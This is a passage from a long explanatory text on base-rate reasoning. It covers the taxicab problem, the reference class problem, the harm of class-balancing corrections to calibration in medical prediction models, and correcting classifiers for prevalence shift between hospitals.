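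The statistician Andrew Gelman makes a similar point in a blog post, *Implicit assumptions in the Tversky/Kahneman example of the blue and green taxicabs*. He writes that neither version is fully specified, because both rely on unstated assumptions of independence or random sampling. One reader of the post imagines a Green company that has 85% of the cabs but only 5% to 10% of the accidents, because it hires strictly and tracks its drivers by GPS.

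The best case for using 15% is that the problem gives no reason to think either company's drivers are worse. Equal accident rates are then a sensible default, and doubts about them change the answer only a little. If Blue cabs were equally likely to have half or double the accident rate of Green ones, the posterior would be 45%. Defending 80% by appeal to accident rates would require Blue cabs to have 5.7 times as many accidents per cab as Green ones, and nothing in the problem supports that.

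Ignoring the size of a group is also clearly a mistake when the rates are known. In one of Bar-Hillel's problems, 80% of young adults were married, and the suicide rate was three times as high among single people as among married people. Bar-Hillel asked what share of the suicides were single people. The median answer was 75%. The correct answer is 43%, because the odds that a person who died by suicide was single are 20/80 × 3, or 3 to 4.

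### What the witness's 80% measures

The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen argued in *Can Human Irrationality Be Experimentally Demonstrated?* (1981) that the share of cabs in the city has no bearing on this accident. The witness's accuracy depends on causes such as eyesight and lighting, which fleet size does not affect. If the Green company bought more cabs, the witness would see no worse, so Cohen concluded that the testimony would remain just as credible and that people who answer 80% are making no mistake.

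Cohen also gave a medical example. A patient has one of two diseases, the first 19 times as common as the second. A test that is right 80% of the time indicates the second. Bayes' rule gives the rarer disease a probability of 4/23, or about 17%. Cohen agreed that a hospital administrator who wants as many correct diagnoses as possible should use this figure, but thought that the patient, who cares about a single case, should trust the test.

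But every patient is a single case. Of 1,000 such patients, 50 have the rare disease, and the test correctly indicates it for 40 of them. It also wrongly indicates it for 190 of the 950 others. If all 230 patients with this result trust the test, 190 will choose the wrong treatment. A patient would need a reason other than the test result to expect to be among the 40, because all 230 have that result. Cohen's position is stronger for the cab, because the juror does not know how often cabs of each colour have accidents.

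In *Bayes's Theorem and Reliability*, Sherry (2005) replies to the philosopher Levin, who also defended the answer of 80%. Levin argued that calling a witness 80% reliable normally means that 80% of the witness's statements are true, so the problem already contains its answer. Sherry objects that the court measured the witness's sensitivity to each colour, while jurors need the predictive value of a report of "Blue", which depends on the prior. Sherry adds that jurors might revise this prior if they heard that Blue cabs have more accidents or often drive in that part of town.

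Levin's interpretation also conflicts with the numbers in the problem. If reports of either colour were right 80% of the time in ordinary traffic, Blue cabs would make up 80% of the cabs the witness calls Blue and 20% of those the witness calls Green. At least 20% of all cabs would then have to be Blue, but only 15% are.

Even if the 80% means what the court measured, it may not apply on the street. Michael Birnbaum showed this in 1983 using signal detection theory, in which a witness sees an uncertain colour and must decide how blue it has to look before saying "Blue". A witness who knows that Blue cabs are rare has reason to set a stricter standard. With a stricter standard, the witness misses more Blue cabs but calls fewer Green cabs Blue, so the error rates depend on the mix of cabs the witness expects.

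Suppose the court showed the witness equal numbers of Blue and Green cabs, and the witness's impressions of the two colours follow overlapping bell curves of equal width. On the street, the witness adopts the standard that produces the fewest errors when 15% of cabs are Blue. With the same eyesight, the witness now says "Blue" for 42.5% of Blue cabs and 3.1% of Green ones. The likelihood ratio rises from 4 to about 14, and the posterior from 41% to 71%.

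A witness may also identify one colour more accurately than the other, which a single accuracy figure does not show. In an example from Sherry, a witness recognises 50% of Blue cabs and 85% of Green ones. This witness is right 80% of the time in a test with 15% Blue cabs, but only 67.5% of the time in a test with equal numbers of each colour.

| Witness | Says "Blue" for Blue cabs | Says "Blue" for Green cabs | Posterior for Blue |
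|---|---|---|---|
| Same error rates as in the court's test | 80% | 20% | 41% |
| Stricter standard on the street | 42.5% | 3.1% | 71% |
| Sherry's uneven witness | 50% | 15% | 37% |

Bar-Hillel treats the witness's error rates as constant whatever the mix of cabs. This common assumption is reasonable for many instruments, but a human witness may have expectations about which cabs are common.

### Permitted or required to use a base rate

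Koehler's *The Base Rate Fallacy Reconsidered* (1996) reviewed the research and concluded that psychologists had exaggerated the fallacy. It argued that people almost always give base rates some weight, and that few tasks fit the simple Bayesian framework clearly enough for a stated base rate to be used automatically as the prior. The journal published replies from many researchers alongside the article.

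Levi (1996), in *Fallacy and controversy about base rates*, argued that Koehler was not sensitive enough to the difference between requiring people to equate a probability with a base rate and permitting them to do so. This difference matters in the cab problem. If a clerk draws a cab at random from the city's register, anyone who knows the shares should give Blue a probability of 15%. For a cab in an accident, a juror may choose 15% by assuming that the companies have equal accident rates, but choosing 10% or 30% would not contradict any fact in the problem.

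Levi also allows indeterminate probabilities. A juror with no grounds for choosing between priors of 10% and 30% can keep the whole range, which gives posteriors from 31% to 63% after the testimony. This avoids false precision, but it works only if something limits the prior. If any prior from 0 to 100% is allowed, the testimony leaves that range unchanged.

*Are base rates a natural category of information?* (1996) questions the division between base rates and evidence about the case. Experiments on the fallacy depend on this division, but information in real settings may not come sorted this way. The intercom percentages, for example, describe the fleets just as the base rate does. This matters more for the psychology than for the calculation, because multiplying the odds in a different order gives the same result.

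*Throwing out the baby with the bathwater?* (1996) accepts much of Koehler's criticism but defends laboratory experiments and the Bayesian standard as useful. This defense seems right for problems that specify how the case was chosen, such as the urn version of the engineers and lawyers experiment. It is less clearly right for the cab problem, where a participant can reject the answer of 41% without making an error, by questioning an assumption.

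In his reply, *Why do frequency formats improve Bayesian reasoning?*, Gerd Gigerenzer describes driving to an American consulate for an HIV test, part of his green card application. About 0.02% of German men had the virus, and the test detected 99% of infections, with a false positive rate of 0.5%, so a positive result would mean about a 4% probability of infection. But Gigerenzer belonged to several groups with different base rates and wondered which to use. In a group where 1% have the virus, the probability after a positive result would be 67%.

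### The same cab in a smaller class

Suppose the accident happened in a neighbourhood where 60% of the cabs are Blue. The prior odds that the cab was Blue are then 60 to 40, and the testimony raises them to 6 to 1, a probability of about 86%. The cab belongs both to the city's cabs and to the neighbourhood's, and both counts may be correct, but the cab is probably Green if the prior comes from the city and very probably Blue if it comes from the neighbourhood. Philosophers call the difficulty of choosing between such groups the reference class problem.

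Bar-Hillel accepted that the neighbourhood's share should replace the city's if it is known, but added that if it is only an estimate, one cannot discard the city's share. The table below shows why, using 95% intervals for the neighbourhood's share and assuming that the cabs counted are a random sample:

| Blue cabs counted in the neighbourhood | Interval for the share of Blue | Posterior over that interval |
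|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 15% to 95% | 41% to 99% |
| 60 of 100 | 50% to 70% | 80% to 90% |
| 600 of 1,000 | 57% to 63% | 84% to 87% |

The logician John Venn illustrated the problem in the 19th century with John Smith, a fifty-year-old Englishman with consumption (tuberculosis). Smith belongs to indefinitely many classes, and each may have a different death rate. Venn found no strict rule for choosing among them, and treated the choice as a practical compromise between a class that closely resembles the individual and one with enough cases to count.

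Hans Reichenbach, who gave the problem its name, proposed using the narrowest class with reliable statistics. This favours the neighbourhood over the city if the neighbourhood's frequency comes from 1,000 cabs, but not if it comes from only five. The rule does not specify how many cases make a statistic reliable. It also fails when two classes overlap and neither contains the other. For example, if 10% of the cabs on the road at night are Blue, the rule cannot choose between that frequency and the neighbourhood's, because the accident happened at night in the neighbourhood. Reichenbach held that no inference is possible here without more information about the neighbourhood's cabs at night.

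*Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale* (Roth and Tolbert, 2025) discusses an overlap of this kind in a variant of another example of Cohen's. Of 1,000 people at a rodeo, only 10 paid. Nine of the 10 boy scouts paid, and so did 2 of the 3 Canadians. Alfred is the only Canadian scout. The probability that he did not pay seems to be 99% if the class is everyone at the rodeo, 10% if it is the scouts, and 33% if it is the Canadians. But nine scouts and two Canadians add up to 11, and only 10 people paid, so someone who paid must belong to both groups. That person must be Alfred. Class totals can thus contain information about an overlap even when they seem to leave the answer open.

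Henry Kyburg developed more detailed rules, which use intervals instead of single frequencies. Two classes conflict if neither interval lies within the other. If they conflict and one class is part of the other, Kyburg prefers the smaller class. If they do not conflict, he prefers the class with the narrower interval. With 3 Blue cabs among 5, the neighbourhood's interval starts at 14.7%, so it just includes the city's exact 15%, and the rules select the city. With 4 among 5, the interval starts at 28%, so the rules select the neighbourhood. One more Blue cab moves the posterior from 41% to a range of 61% to almost 100%. The rules are precise, but a small change in the data or the confidence level can change which class they select.

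Gigerenzer (1991) argues in *How to Make Cognitive Illusions Disappear* that most so-called errors in probabilistic reasoning, including base-rate neglect, do not violate probability theory. He argues that researchers see them as errors because they ignore distinctions such as that between a single case and a relative frequency. On a strict frequency interpretation, a single accident has no probability, so the participants' answer of 80% cannot be the wrong probability. This protects the participants from criticism but does not help a juror who has to reach a verdict.

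The philosopher Alan Hájek argued in *The Reference Class Problem is Your Problem Too* (2007) that every major interpretation of probability faces some version of the problem. Someone who defines probability by frequencies must choose the class in which to count. Someone who defines it by equally possible cases must choose how to divide up the possibilities. If probability is how strongly evidence supports a conclusion, it depends on which evidence one includes. If it is a physical tendency, it depends on how one describes the situation that has it. Someone who treats probabilities as degrees of belief must decide which frequencies should guide those beliefs. If the beliefs only have to be consistent with one another, the theory gives the juror no basis for choosing between 41% and 86%.

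Hájek himself proposes treating conditional probabilities as basic. The probability of Blue given a cab from the city and the probability of Blue given a cab from the neighbourhood are then different quantities, so they can differ without contradiction. The juror must still decide which to act on. *Reference class problem and probabilities in the individual case* (2023) similarly argues that in medicine, interpreting a probability as a degree of belief instead of a physical tendency does not determine which objective facts should constrain it.

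### When several classes are defensible

The simplest response is to report a range. If both the city's and the neighbourhood's shares are defensible, the probability that the cab was Blue lies between 41% and 86%. This is enough for a decision if the threshold lies outside the range. In a civil case that requires a probability above 50%, the threshold lies inside it, so the court would do better to look for more information, such as each company's accident record in the neighbourhood.

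Another response is to weight the classes. If a juror thinks the two shares are equally likely to be the right one for this accident, the prior is 37.5% and the posterior is 71%. Averaging the two posteriors instead gives 64%, which is wrong because the testimony also makes the neighbourhood's share more credible. The witness would say "Blue" 56% of the time if the neighbourhood's share is right and 29% of the time if the city's is. The weights are a judgment, and another juror could choose different ones.

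A model that pools the classes can derive the weights from data. A simple version uses the Beta formula from the spam filter and treats the city's share as imaginary cabs added to the neighbourhood's count. If the city's share has the weight of 20 cabs, it adds 3 Blue and 17 Green ones. With 3 Blue cabs among 5 in the neighbourhood, the estimated share of Blue cabs is 6/25, or 24%, and the posterior is 56%. With 60 among 100, the estimated share is 52.5% and the posterior is 82%. As the count grows, the prior moves gradually from the city's share to the neighbourhood's, without the sudden switch in Kyburg's rules. If counts are available from many neighbourhoods, the weight can be estimated from them. The more the neighbourhoods differ, the fewer imaginary cabs the city should contribute.

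Pooling can also combine overlapping classes, but this requires a further assumption. The neighbourhood multiplies the city's odds of Blue by 8.5, and night-time multiplies them by 0.63. If location and time of day are independent among Blue cabs and among Green cabs, both factors apply, which gives a prior of 49% and a posterior of 79%. If Blue cabs leave that neighbourhood at night, the assumption is false and the estimate is too high. The modeller must also choose location and time of day over the weather, the day of the week or the age of the driver.

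Roth and Tolbert show that this freedom of choice matters less when a model makes many predictions. Suppose one model uses the neighbourhood and another uses the time of day, and over 200 past accidents they predicted that an average of 60% and 15% of the cabs were Blue. If the police later establish that 90 of the 200 cabs, or 45%, were Blue, both models were wrong for this group, and their makers can correct them. Two models that disagree this much cannot both be right, whatever the true share, so with enough data two equally well-supported models cannot keep disagreeing widely about many cases. They can still disagree about a single cab, because one accident provides no frequency to check them against.

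## A tumour model trained on artificially balanced data

Developers of medical prediction models usually know which frequency to use as the prior, because they can count how many patients in their data have the disease. Yet many change the data before training so that sick and healthy patients are equally common. The model then learns a prior of one half, and the probabilities of disease it gives for real patients are too high unless someone corrects them.

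### Three ways to equalise the classes

Standard learning algorithms minimise the total number of errors, so when a class is rare they can produce a model that behaves much like the constant guess from the first section. To find more of the rare cases, developers often balance the classes in the training data.

Suppose a training set contains 518 malignant and 2,177 benign tumours. Random undersampling deletes 1,659 benign cases at random, leaving 518. Random oversampling draws malignant cases repeatedly until there are 2,177, so most appear several times.

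SMOTE, the synthetic minority oversampling technique, creates new malignant cases instead of copying old ones. It picks a real case, finds its nearest neighbours in the same class (usually five), chooses one of them at random, and places a new case somewhere on the line between the two:

new case = case + λ × (neighbour − case), with λ drawn at random between 0 and 1

If one patient is 30 years old with a 60 mm tumour, her neighbour is 40 with a 100 mm tumour, and λ is 0.3, the synthetic patient is 33 with a 72 mm tumour. Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues (2026), in *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic*, counted 34,416 works citing the 2002 paper that introduced SMOTE. In a random sample of 289 applications of resampling, 37% concerned a clinical or public-health decision.

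### The same ranking with much higher probabilities

*The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* (van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues, 2022) tests how balancing affects a medical model that predicts whether an ovarian tumour is malignant. Such a prediction can help doctors decide whether to operate and whether to refer the patient to a specialist surgeon. The data covered 3,369 premenopausal women, 658 of whom (20%) had a malignant tumour. All the women had surgery, so the 20% applies to surgical patients, not to everyone with an ovarian mass.

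The researchers used the 2,695 women from the example above, 518 with malignant tumours and 2,177 with benign ones, as a training set and kept another 674 for testing. They used logistic regression, which calculates the log odds of malignancy as a constant plus a contribution from each predictor. The predictors were the patient's age, the tumour's diameter and the number of papillary structures, which are small growths that project into the tumour. They trained models on the original data and on data balanced by each of the three methods.

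All the models ranked patients about equally well, with an area under the ROC curve (AUC) of 0.79 to 0.80 with or without balancing.

The models differed greatly in their calibration intercept, the constant one must add to a model's log odds to make its average prediction match the observed frequency. Zero is ideal, and a negative value means the predicted probabilities are too high on average. The intercept was 0.05 or 0.06 for models trained on the original data, but between −1.32 and −1.50 for models trained on balanced data. An intercept of −1.50 means the predicted odds were about 4.5 times too high.

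### Correcting for a known change of prior

The size of this error follows from the odds form of Bayes' rule. A model trained on balanced data gives odds equal to the balanced prior odds times the likelihood ratio of the patient's measurements. Random deletion or copying within a class does not systematically change the distribution of measurements in that class, so the likelihood ratio stays the same. To correct the prediction, divide by the old prior odds and multiply by the new ones:

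correct odds = model's odds × (new prior odds / old prior odds)

If a model trained on balanced data gives a patient a 60% probability of malignancy, the odds are 1.5. The prior odds in the balanced data are 1, but if 20% of tumours are actually malignant, they should be 1 to 4. The correct odds for this patient are then 1.5 × 1/4 = 0.375, a probability of 27%. The same correction changes 90% to 69% and 50% to 20%.

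Elkan proved this result in 2001 as a theorem about how a probability should change with the base rate. It applies to any classifier whose probabilities are correct for the old base rate, as long as each class keeps the same distribution of features. For a predicted probability p, an old base rate b and a new one b′, the formula is

corrected probability = p × b′/b / (p × b′/b + (1 − p) × (1 − b′)/(1 − b))

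The correction adds the same constant to the log odds of every prediction. For the ovarian models, this constant is ln(518/2177), or −1.44. It is close to the measured intercepts and lies within the 95% confidence intervals of both the largest and the smallest. The developers could therefore have calculated the error introduced by balancing before training.

The researchers' simulations also agree with the formula. At base rates of 1%, 10% and 30%, the formula gives intercepts of −4.6, −2.2 and −0.8. The median intercepts after balancing were no higher than −4.5, −2.1 and −0.7. When the researchers re-estimated the constant on the original training data, the median intercepts returned to nearly zero.

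Political scientists can use the same correction when they study rare events. *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data* (King and Zeng, 2001) describes a dataset of 303,814 observations, each a pair of countries in a given year, with only 1,042 pairs at war. Measuring a new variable for every pair would be expensive. A researcher can instead measure it for all the wars and a random sample of the peaceful pairs, then correct the model's constant term, which can save up to 99% of the variable costs of data collection. If the sample contains equal numbers of both classes, a 90% predicted probability of war becomes 3% after the correction.

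King and Zeng report that epidemiologists usually attribute the method to a 1979 paper by Prentice and Pyke, and econometricians to a 1977 paper by Manski and Lerman, who credited an unpublished comment by Daniel McFadden.

### Balancing compared with a lower threshold

A developer who cares only about classification might accept wrong probabilities in exchange for finding more malignant tumours. The ovarian study shows that a lower decision threshold finds about as many:

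| Training data and threshold | Calibration intercept | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original data, 50% | 0.05 to 0.06 | 29–31% | 96% |
| Original data, 19.2% | 0.05 to 0.06 | 69–75% | 74–78% |
| Balanced data, 50% | −1.50 to −1.32 | 69–75% | 74–78% |

The study gives one range for the last two rows together. They are similar because the formula turns a balanced model's 50% into 19.2%, the share of malignant tumours in the original training set, so the two thresholds select roughly the same patients.

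Balancing also implicitly sets how bad missing a malignant tumour is relative to a false alarm. By the threshold rule from the first section, a threshold of 19.2% is right if a miss is 4.2 times as bad as a false alarm. But this ratio is just the number of benign tumours divided by the number of malignant ones. If only 1% of tumours were malignant, balancing would imply that a miss is 99 times as bad, even though the consequences for the patients were the same.

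Elkan shows how to choose the class sizes for a given threshold t instead. If the learning algorithm uses a threshold of one half, one should multiply the number of common cases by t/(1 − t). For a threshold of 10%, this reduces the 2,177 benign cases to 242, fewer than the 518 malignant ones. But Elkan recommends training on the data as given and applying the threshold to the resulting probabilities. If doctors later disagree about the costs, they can change the threshold without retraining the model.

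Doctors who apply their own threshold to a balanced model will refer too many patients. If they intend to refer those with a probability above 30%, they will in fact refer those above about 9%. The researchers measured the harm with net benefit, which counts the true positives and subtracts the false positives, weighted by the cost ratio that the threshold implies:

net benefit = (true positives − t/(1 − t) × false positives) / number of patients

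At a threshold of 50%, one false positive cancels one true positive. The standard model trained on the original data finds about 43 of the 140 malignant tumours in the test set and has about 21 false positives, a net gain of 22. A balanced model with a sensitivity of 72% and a specificity of 76%, the middle of the ranges in the table, finds 101 but has 128 false positives, a net loss of 27, which is worse than referring nobody. In the study, the net benefit of the balanced models was negative at every threshold from 30% upwards.

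Some developers balance the test data too, which hides the problem. On a test set that is half malignant, 75% of the tumours this balanced model flags would be malignant, but among patients with a 20% base rate, only 43% would be. Intharah and colleagues examined the full texts of 110 applications and found that 46 reported results on resampled test data and only 2 assessed calibration.

### Other algorithms and ten clinical datasets

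Logistic regression is a simple model, so the result might not extend to more flexible ones. In *The harms of class imbalance corrections for machine learning based prediction models*, Carriero, Luijken and colleagues (2024) simulated 18 situations with base rates of 50%, 20% and 2%. They compared six algorithms, each with four kinds of balancing and with none. When classes were unequal, models trained with balancing generally overestimated risk, and on average none was better calibrated than the models trained without it. Two of the algorithms, RUSBoost and EasyEnsemble, undersample internally. At a 20% base rate, their median calibration intercepts were −1.27 and −1.30 even on the original data, close to the −1.39 that the formula gives.

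Adjusting the constant afterwards brought the average prediction into line with the observed frequency, but did not always correct predictions that were too extreme or too moderate. Using an intensive-care dataset, the researchers trained models on 976 patients, of whom 166 died within 90 days, and tested them on 33,122 others. All the models trained on balanced data similarly overestimated the risk of death.

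Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026), in *Tipping the Balance*, repeated the comparison on ten clinical datasets with 605,842 patients, using eight types of model. The median change in AUC was −0.002 for oversampling, −0.004 for undersampling and −0.01 for SMOTE. The predictions became less accurate. The median Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 or 0), rose by 0.029 to 0.080.

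The increase was much larger in some datasets. One model predicted undiagnosed diabetes, which 4% of people in the data had. Undersampling left its AUC at 0.83 but raised its Brier score from 0.027 to 0.184. Assigning everybody a probability of 4% would have scored 0.038, so the balanced model's probabilities were much worse than the base rate alone, although it ranked people well.

Their results also allow a check of the prior-correction formula. The table compares its constant with the measured calibration intercepts in four of the datasets:

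| Prediction and model | Base rate | Formula | Original data | Undersampling | Oversampling | SMOTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coronary artery disease, logistic regression | 11.1% | −2.08 | 0.05 | −2.12 | −2.08 | −2.05 |
| Self-reported diabetes, neural network | 13.9% | −1.82 | −0.09 | −1.83 | −1.71 | −1.47 |
| Undiagnosed diabetes, boosted trees | 4.0% | −3.18 | −0.20 | −3.42 | −3.27 | −1.81 |
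| Death within 48 hours, boosted trees | 4.6% | −3.03 | −0.05 | −3.16 | −0.91 | −0.36 |

The formula is close in all four with undersampling, and for every method with logistic regression. But boosted trees, which add up the predictions of many small decision trees, shifted much less after SMOTE than the formula implies, and in one case also after oversampling. Not every dataset is suitable for this check. A model of cardiovascular death, for example, had an intercept of −3.30 even without balancing, so something other than resampling had distorted its probabilities.

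### When synthetic cases change the likelihoods

Liu (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, tested the formula on boosted trees trained with SMOTE. The study measured expected calibration error, which groups predictions into ten bins and averages the gap between predicted and observed frequencies. Across five public datasets, the formula raised the error from 0.090 to 0.096. On census income data, it more than doubled the error.

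Liu credits a 2015 study by Dal Pozzolo and colleagues with showing that the correction works for undersampling. Liu says the correction fails with SMOTE because synthetic cases change the likelihoods as well as the prior. This is a hypothesis, but theoretical work reviewed by Intharah and colleagues supports its premise by showing that the points SMOTE generates do not generally follow the distribution of the real rare cases.

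This can happen in the ovarian data, where each patient has a whole number of papillary structures. Interpolating between a patient with one structure and a patient with three can produce a synthetic patient with 1.6, unless the program rounds the result. A decision tree can separate such impossible values from real ones, so the synthetic cases may raise its predictions only where there are no real patients. The formula would then lower predictions for real patients that the synthetic cases had not raised. Logistic regression cannot isolate a narrow range of values, which may be why its intercepts in the table match the formula even after SMOTE.

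A similar explanation might apply to plain copies, because a large tree can put all the copies of one patient in a small group of their own, where they hardly affect its predictions for anyone else. Carriero and colleagues found that random forests, which average many such trees, often stayed well calibrated after oversampling in their simulations, though not on the intensive-care data.

When the formula does not apply, developers can recalibrate with data. They set aside some cases with the original class frequencies and fit a curve that converts the model's scores into observed frequencies. In Liu's test, one such method, isotonic regression, reduced the error from 0.090 to 0.026. However, it uses data that could have trained the model, and the AUC fell from 0.863 to 0.835.

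Liu also found that undersampling did the most damage where one class was 70 times as common as the other. It left only about 50 training cases, and the calibration error rose from 0.008 to 0.395. Liu attributes this mainly to the small sample, because a model trained on another random sample of the same size had an error of 0.397. But that sample was also balanced, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of sample size from that of the wrong prior. A model that gave everyone a probability of one half would have an error of 0.486 on these data, so the wrong prior could account for the whole increase.

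### Reasons to balance anyway

Developers often balance their data because they have very few rare cases. Allison (2012), in *Logistic Regression for Rare Events*, explains that the difficulty comes from the number of rare cases, not their percentage. Having 20 events among 1,000 cases is a problem, but having 2,000 among 100,000 is not, although the share is 2% in both. Balancing does not solve this, because undersampling keeps the same 20 events and discards other data, while copying rare cases adds no new patients.

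With few events, ordinary logistic regression underestimates the probability of the rare class. King and Zeng give a rough formula for this bias in a model with one predictor whose effect is known. With 20 events in 1,000 cases, the log odds are too low by about 0.02, whereas balancing the classes would raise them by 3.9. They also give simulated examples where the bias is large enough to matter, but they recommend a correction that estimates the bias itself.

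Balancing is easier to justify for some algorithms. Elkan notes that a common method of simplifying decision trees can produce a tree that always predicts the majority class and so never finds rare cases. Intharah and colleagues describe a 2019 benchmark by Kovács in which SMOTE raised the average AUC of decision trees from 0.812 to 0.881 over 104 datasets. In the simulations of Carriero and colleagues, every kind of balancing improved how well support vector machines and random forests ranked cases at a 2% base rate.

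These gains are smaller or absent with stronger models. In Intharah and colleagues' own comparison, SMOTE did not significantly improve AUC for random forests and boosted trees. They also measured the geometric mean of sensitivity and specificity, which is high only when a model identifies both classes well. Tuning the threshold without resampling beat SMOTE on this measure by a median of about 0.04. Balancing can also make the probabilities less accurate even when it improves the ranking. In a dataset of 3.7 million blood-sugar measurements from intensive care, Andersen and colleagues found that undersampling raised the AUC from 0.88 to 0.91 but worsened the Brier score from 0.016 to 0.118.

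Another reason to balance the data is that deep neural networks learn from small batches of cases. If a class makes up 1% of the data, 72% of random batches of 32 cases contain none of it. Drawing batches with equal class frequencies ensures that the network regularly trains on the rare class. But Intharah and colleagues describe image recognition research in which training most of the network on the natural frequencies, then retraining only its final classifier on balanced samples, worked better. This suggests that balancing mainly helps the network choose between classes, not learn useful features.

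### Subtracting the prior from a network's scores

Some developers want every class to count equally, however rare it is. An app that identifies thousands of plant species, for example, might be of little use if it recognised only the common ones. The appropriate measure is then the balanced error, the average of the error rates within each class. Menon, Jayasumana and colleagues (2020) explain in *Long-Tail Learning via Logit Adjustment* that a classifier minimises this error by choosing the class with the highest likelihood, ignoring the prior.

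A neural network trained on the original data can do this without any resampling. It gives each class a score, called a logit, and turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by their sum. Since a posterior is proportional to the prior times the likelihood, subtracting the logarithm of the prior leaves only the likelihood:

adjusted score = logit − log(class frequency)

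In the three-class example from the first section, A, C and D had priors of 10%, 60% and 30%. After the sign, their posteriors were 31%, 23% and 46%, so D was the most probable class. Dividing each posterior by its prior and rescaling gives 62%, 8% and 31%, so the adjusted choice is A, the class that fits the sign best. The rescaled values are the posteriors for a population in which the three classes are equally common. The adjustment therefore applies the prior-correction formula in reverse, from the real frequencies to equal ones. Because it happens after training, the original probabilities remain available for other decisions.

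Menon and colleagues also build the adjustment into training by adding the log class frequencies to the logits when they calculate the network's error. The network then learns scores that leave out the prior. The adjustment also pushes the network to separate rare classes from common ones by a wider margin. For two classes whose frequencies differ by a factor of 100, the extra margin is ln(100), or about 4.6. Simply giving errors on rare classes more weight has little effect once a network fits its training data perfectly, because an error of zero remains zero whatever its weight.

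The subtraction is exact only if the network's probabilities are correct, and neural networks' probabilities often aren't. Menon and colleagues therefore multiply the log frequency by a number that developers can tune. *Prior2Posterior* (2024) proposes replacing the counted frequencies with an effective prior calculated from the model's own predictions. This would change nothing for ordinary logistic regression, because its average predictions on the training data equal the class frequencies in that data. If a network's average predictions differ from those frequencies, correcting with the counted frequencies would subtract the wrong amount.

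## An image classifier moved to a hospital with a different disease rate

The ovarian tumour model's developers knew the class frequency both in their balanced data and among real patients, so they could correct the model's probabilities. A hospital that installs a classifier developed elsewhere often knows only the frequency in the development data. It has plenty of new images but no confirmed diagnoses for them. It can still estimate its own disease rate from the classifier's output on those images, provided that images of sick patients look the same as they did at the original hospital, and so do images of healthy patients.

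### Thirty image tasks with a changed class frequency

Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues measured what happens to a classifier when only the class frequencies change (*Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*, 2023). They collected 30 public medical tasks, including X-rays, brain scans, endoscopy and photographs of the retina. Each task had 1,200 to 121,583 images and two to eight classes. For each one, they trained a neural network with balanced classes and tested it on a balanced set. They then drew more test sets from held-back images, making the most common class up to ten times as common as the rarest.

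An illustration in the study uses a classifier with a sensitivity of 80% and a false positive rate of 10%. These two rates fix all its other scores once the prevalence is known:

| Per 100 images | 50 malignant | 10 malignant |
|---|---|---|
| Malignant images flagged | 40 | 8 |
| Benign images flagged | 5 | 9 |
| Positive predictive value | 89% | 47% |
| Accuracy | 85% | 89% |
| Accuracy of always guessing the commoner class | 50% | 90% |
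| F1 score | 0.84 | 0.59 |
| Matthews correlation coefficient | 0.70 | 0.56 |

The F1 score is the harmonic mean of sensitivity and positive predictive value, and the Matthews coefficient is the correlation between the predicted and true classes. Both fall, even though the classifier classifies each kind of image as before. Accuracy rises, but always guessing the more common class would now be more accurate than using the classifier.

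In the 30 tasks, calibration generally got worse as the class frequencies became less balanced. Scores from the balanced test also became a poor guide to performance. At a ratio of 10 to 1, the F1 score differed from its balanced value by up to 0.46 and the Matthews coefficient by up to 0.32. Accuracy differed by up to 0.18 before the researchers recalibrated the networks and by up to 0.41 afterwards. The larger difference does not mean that recalibration did harm, because the accuracy of a two-class model that always guessed the more common class would rise by the same amount, from 50% to 91%.

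Decision thresholds did not transfer either. When one class is ten times rarer than the other, predicting it requires ten times stronger evidence than on balanced data, so a threshold tuned on the balanced set flags too many cases. Recalibrating the networks for the new frequencies and then choosing the most probable class reduced the expected cost by 25% on average.

Few researchers take these steps. Godau and colleagues found 53 studies from 2020 to early 2023 that used the same datasets, and only one mentioned recalibration. About three quarters did not report how they turned scores into decisions.

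### A workflow for the new hospital

Godau and colleagues propose five steps:

1. Estimate the prevalence at the new hospital from medical records, epidemiological research or the new images, and check that the disease causes the appearance of the image.
2. Recalibrate the classifier for that prevalence.
3. Choose a performance measure that uses the new prevalence.
4. Derive the decision rule from the recalibrated probabilities and the costs of error.
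5. Validate the result on data from the new hospital.

For the second step, many developers use temperature scaling, which divides a network's scores by a single number to make its probabilities less extreme. With two classes, this divides the log odds by that number. Log odds of zero stay at zero, so a patient with a 50% probability keeps it at any disease rate, and temperature scaling cannot correct a change in prevalence. Godau and colleagues therefore also add a constant for each class. They fit the divisor and the constants on the old validation images, weighting each class by its new frequency divided by its old one. If the old images are half malignant and the new prevalence is 10%, each malignant image gets a weight of 0.2 and each benign one 1.8. Their method kept the calibration error close to zero at every ratio they tried.

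For the third step they use expected cost. For two classes, with a cost for each kind of error, it is

expected cost = prevalence × miss rate × cost of a miss + (1 − prevalence) × false positive rate × cost of a false alarm

With both costs set to 1, the classifier in the table has an expected cost of 0.15 on balanced data. At 10% prevalence, the expected cost is 0.02 + 0.09 = 0.11, which is the classifier's error rate at the new hospital. The developers can calculate this before the hospital has any confirmed diagnoses.

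The results stayed good when the researchers deliberately used slightly wrong prevalence estimates. But their "new hospitals" were random subsamples of the same datasets, so malignant images looked the same before and after the move. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about a hospital with different scanners or patients, which is why the fifth step matters.

### Label shift and covariate shift

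The assumption behind the workflow is label shift, meaning that the class frequencies change while each class keeps its distribution of features:

P_new(image | class) = P_old(image | class), but P_new(class) ≠ P_old(class)

Under covariate shift, the mix of images changes instead, while each image keeps its probability of disease:

P_new(class | image) = P_old(class | image), but P_new(image) ≠ P_old(image)

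The same observation can lead to very different conclusions under the two assumptions. Suppose the classifier from the illustration comes from a hospital where 10% of patients have the disease. It flags 17% of patients there and 31% at a new hospital.

| | Old hospital | New hospital under label shift | New hospital under covariate shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients flagged | 17% | 31% | 31% |
| Probability of disease if flagged | 47% | 77% | 47% |
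| Probability of disease if not flagged | 2.4% | 8.7% | 2.4% |
| Prevalence | 10% | 30% | 16% |

The flags alone give no reason to choose one column over the other. In *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018) base the choice on the direction of cause and effect. Pneumonia causes coughing and shadows on an X-ray. During an outbreak more people have pneumonia, but the disease produces the same signs as before, so P(cough | pneumonia) stays the same while P(pneumonia | cough) rises. Under covariate shift, the second probability would stay fixed, so a doctor who relied on that assumption would underestimate the probability of pneumonia throughout the epidemic.

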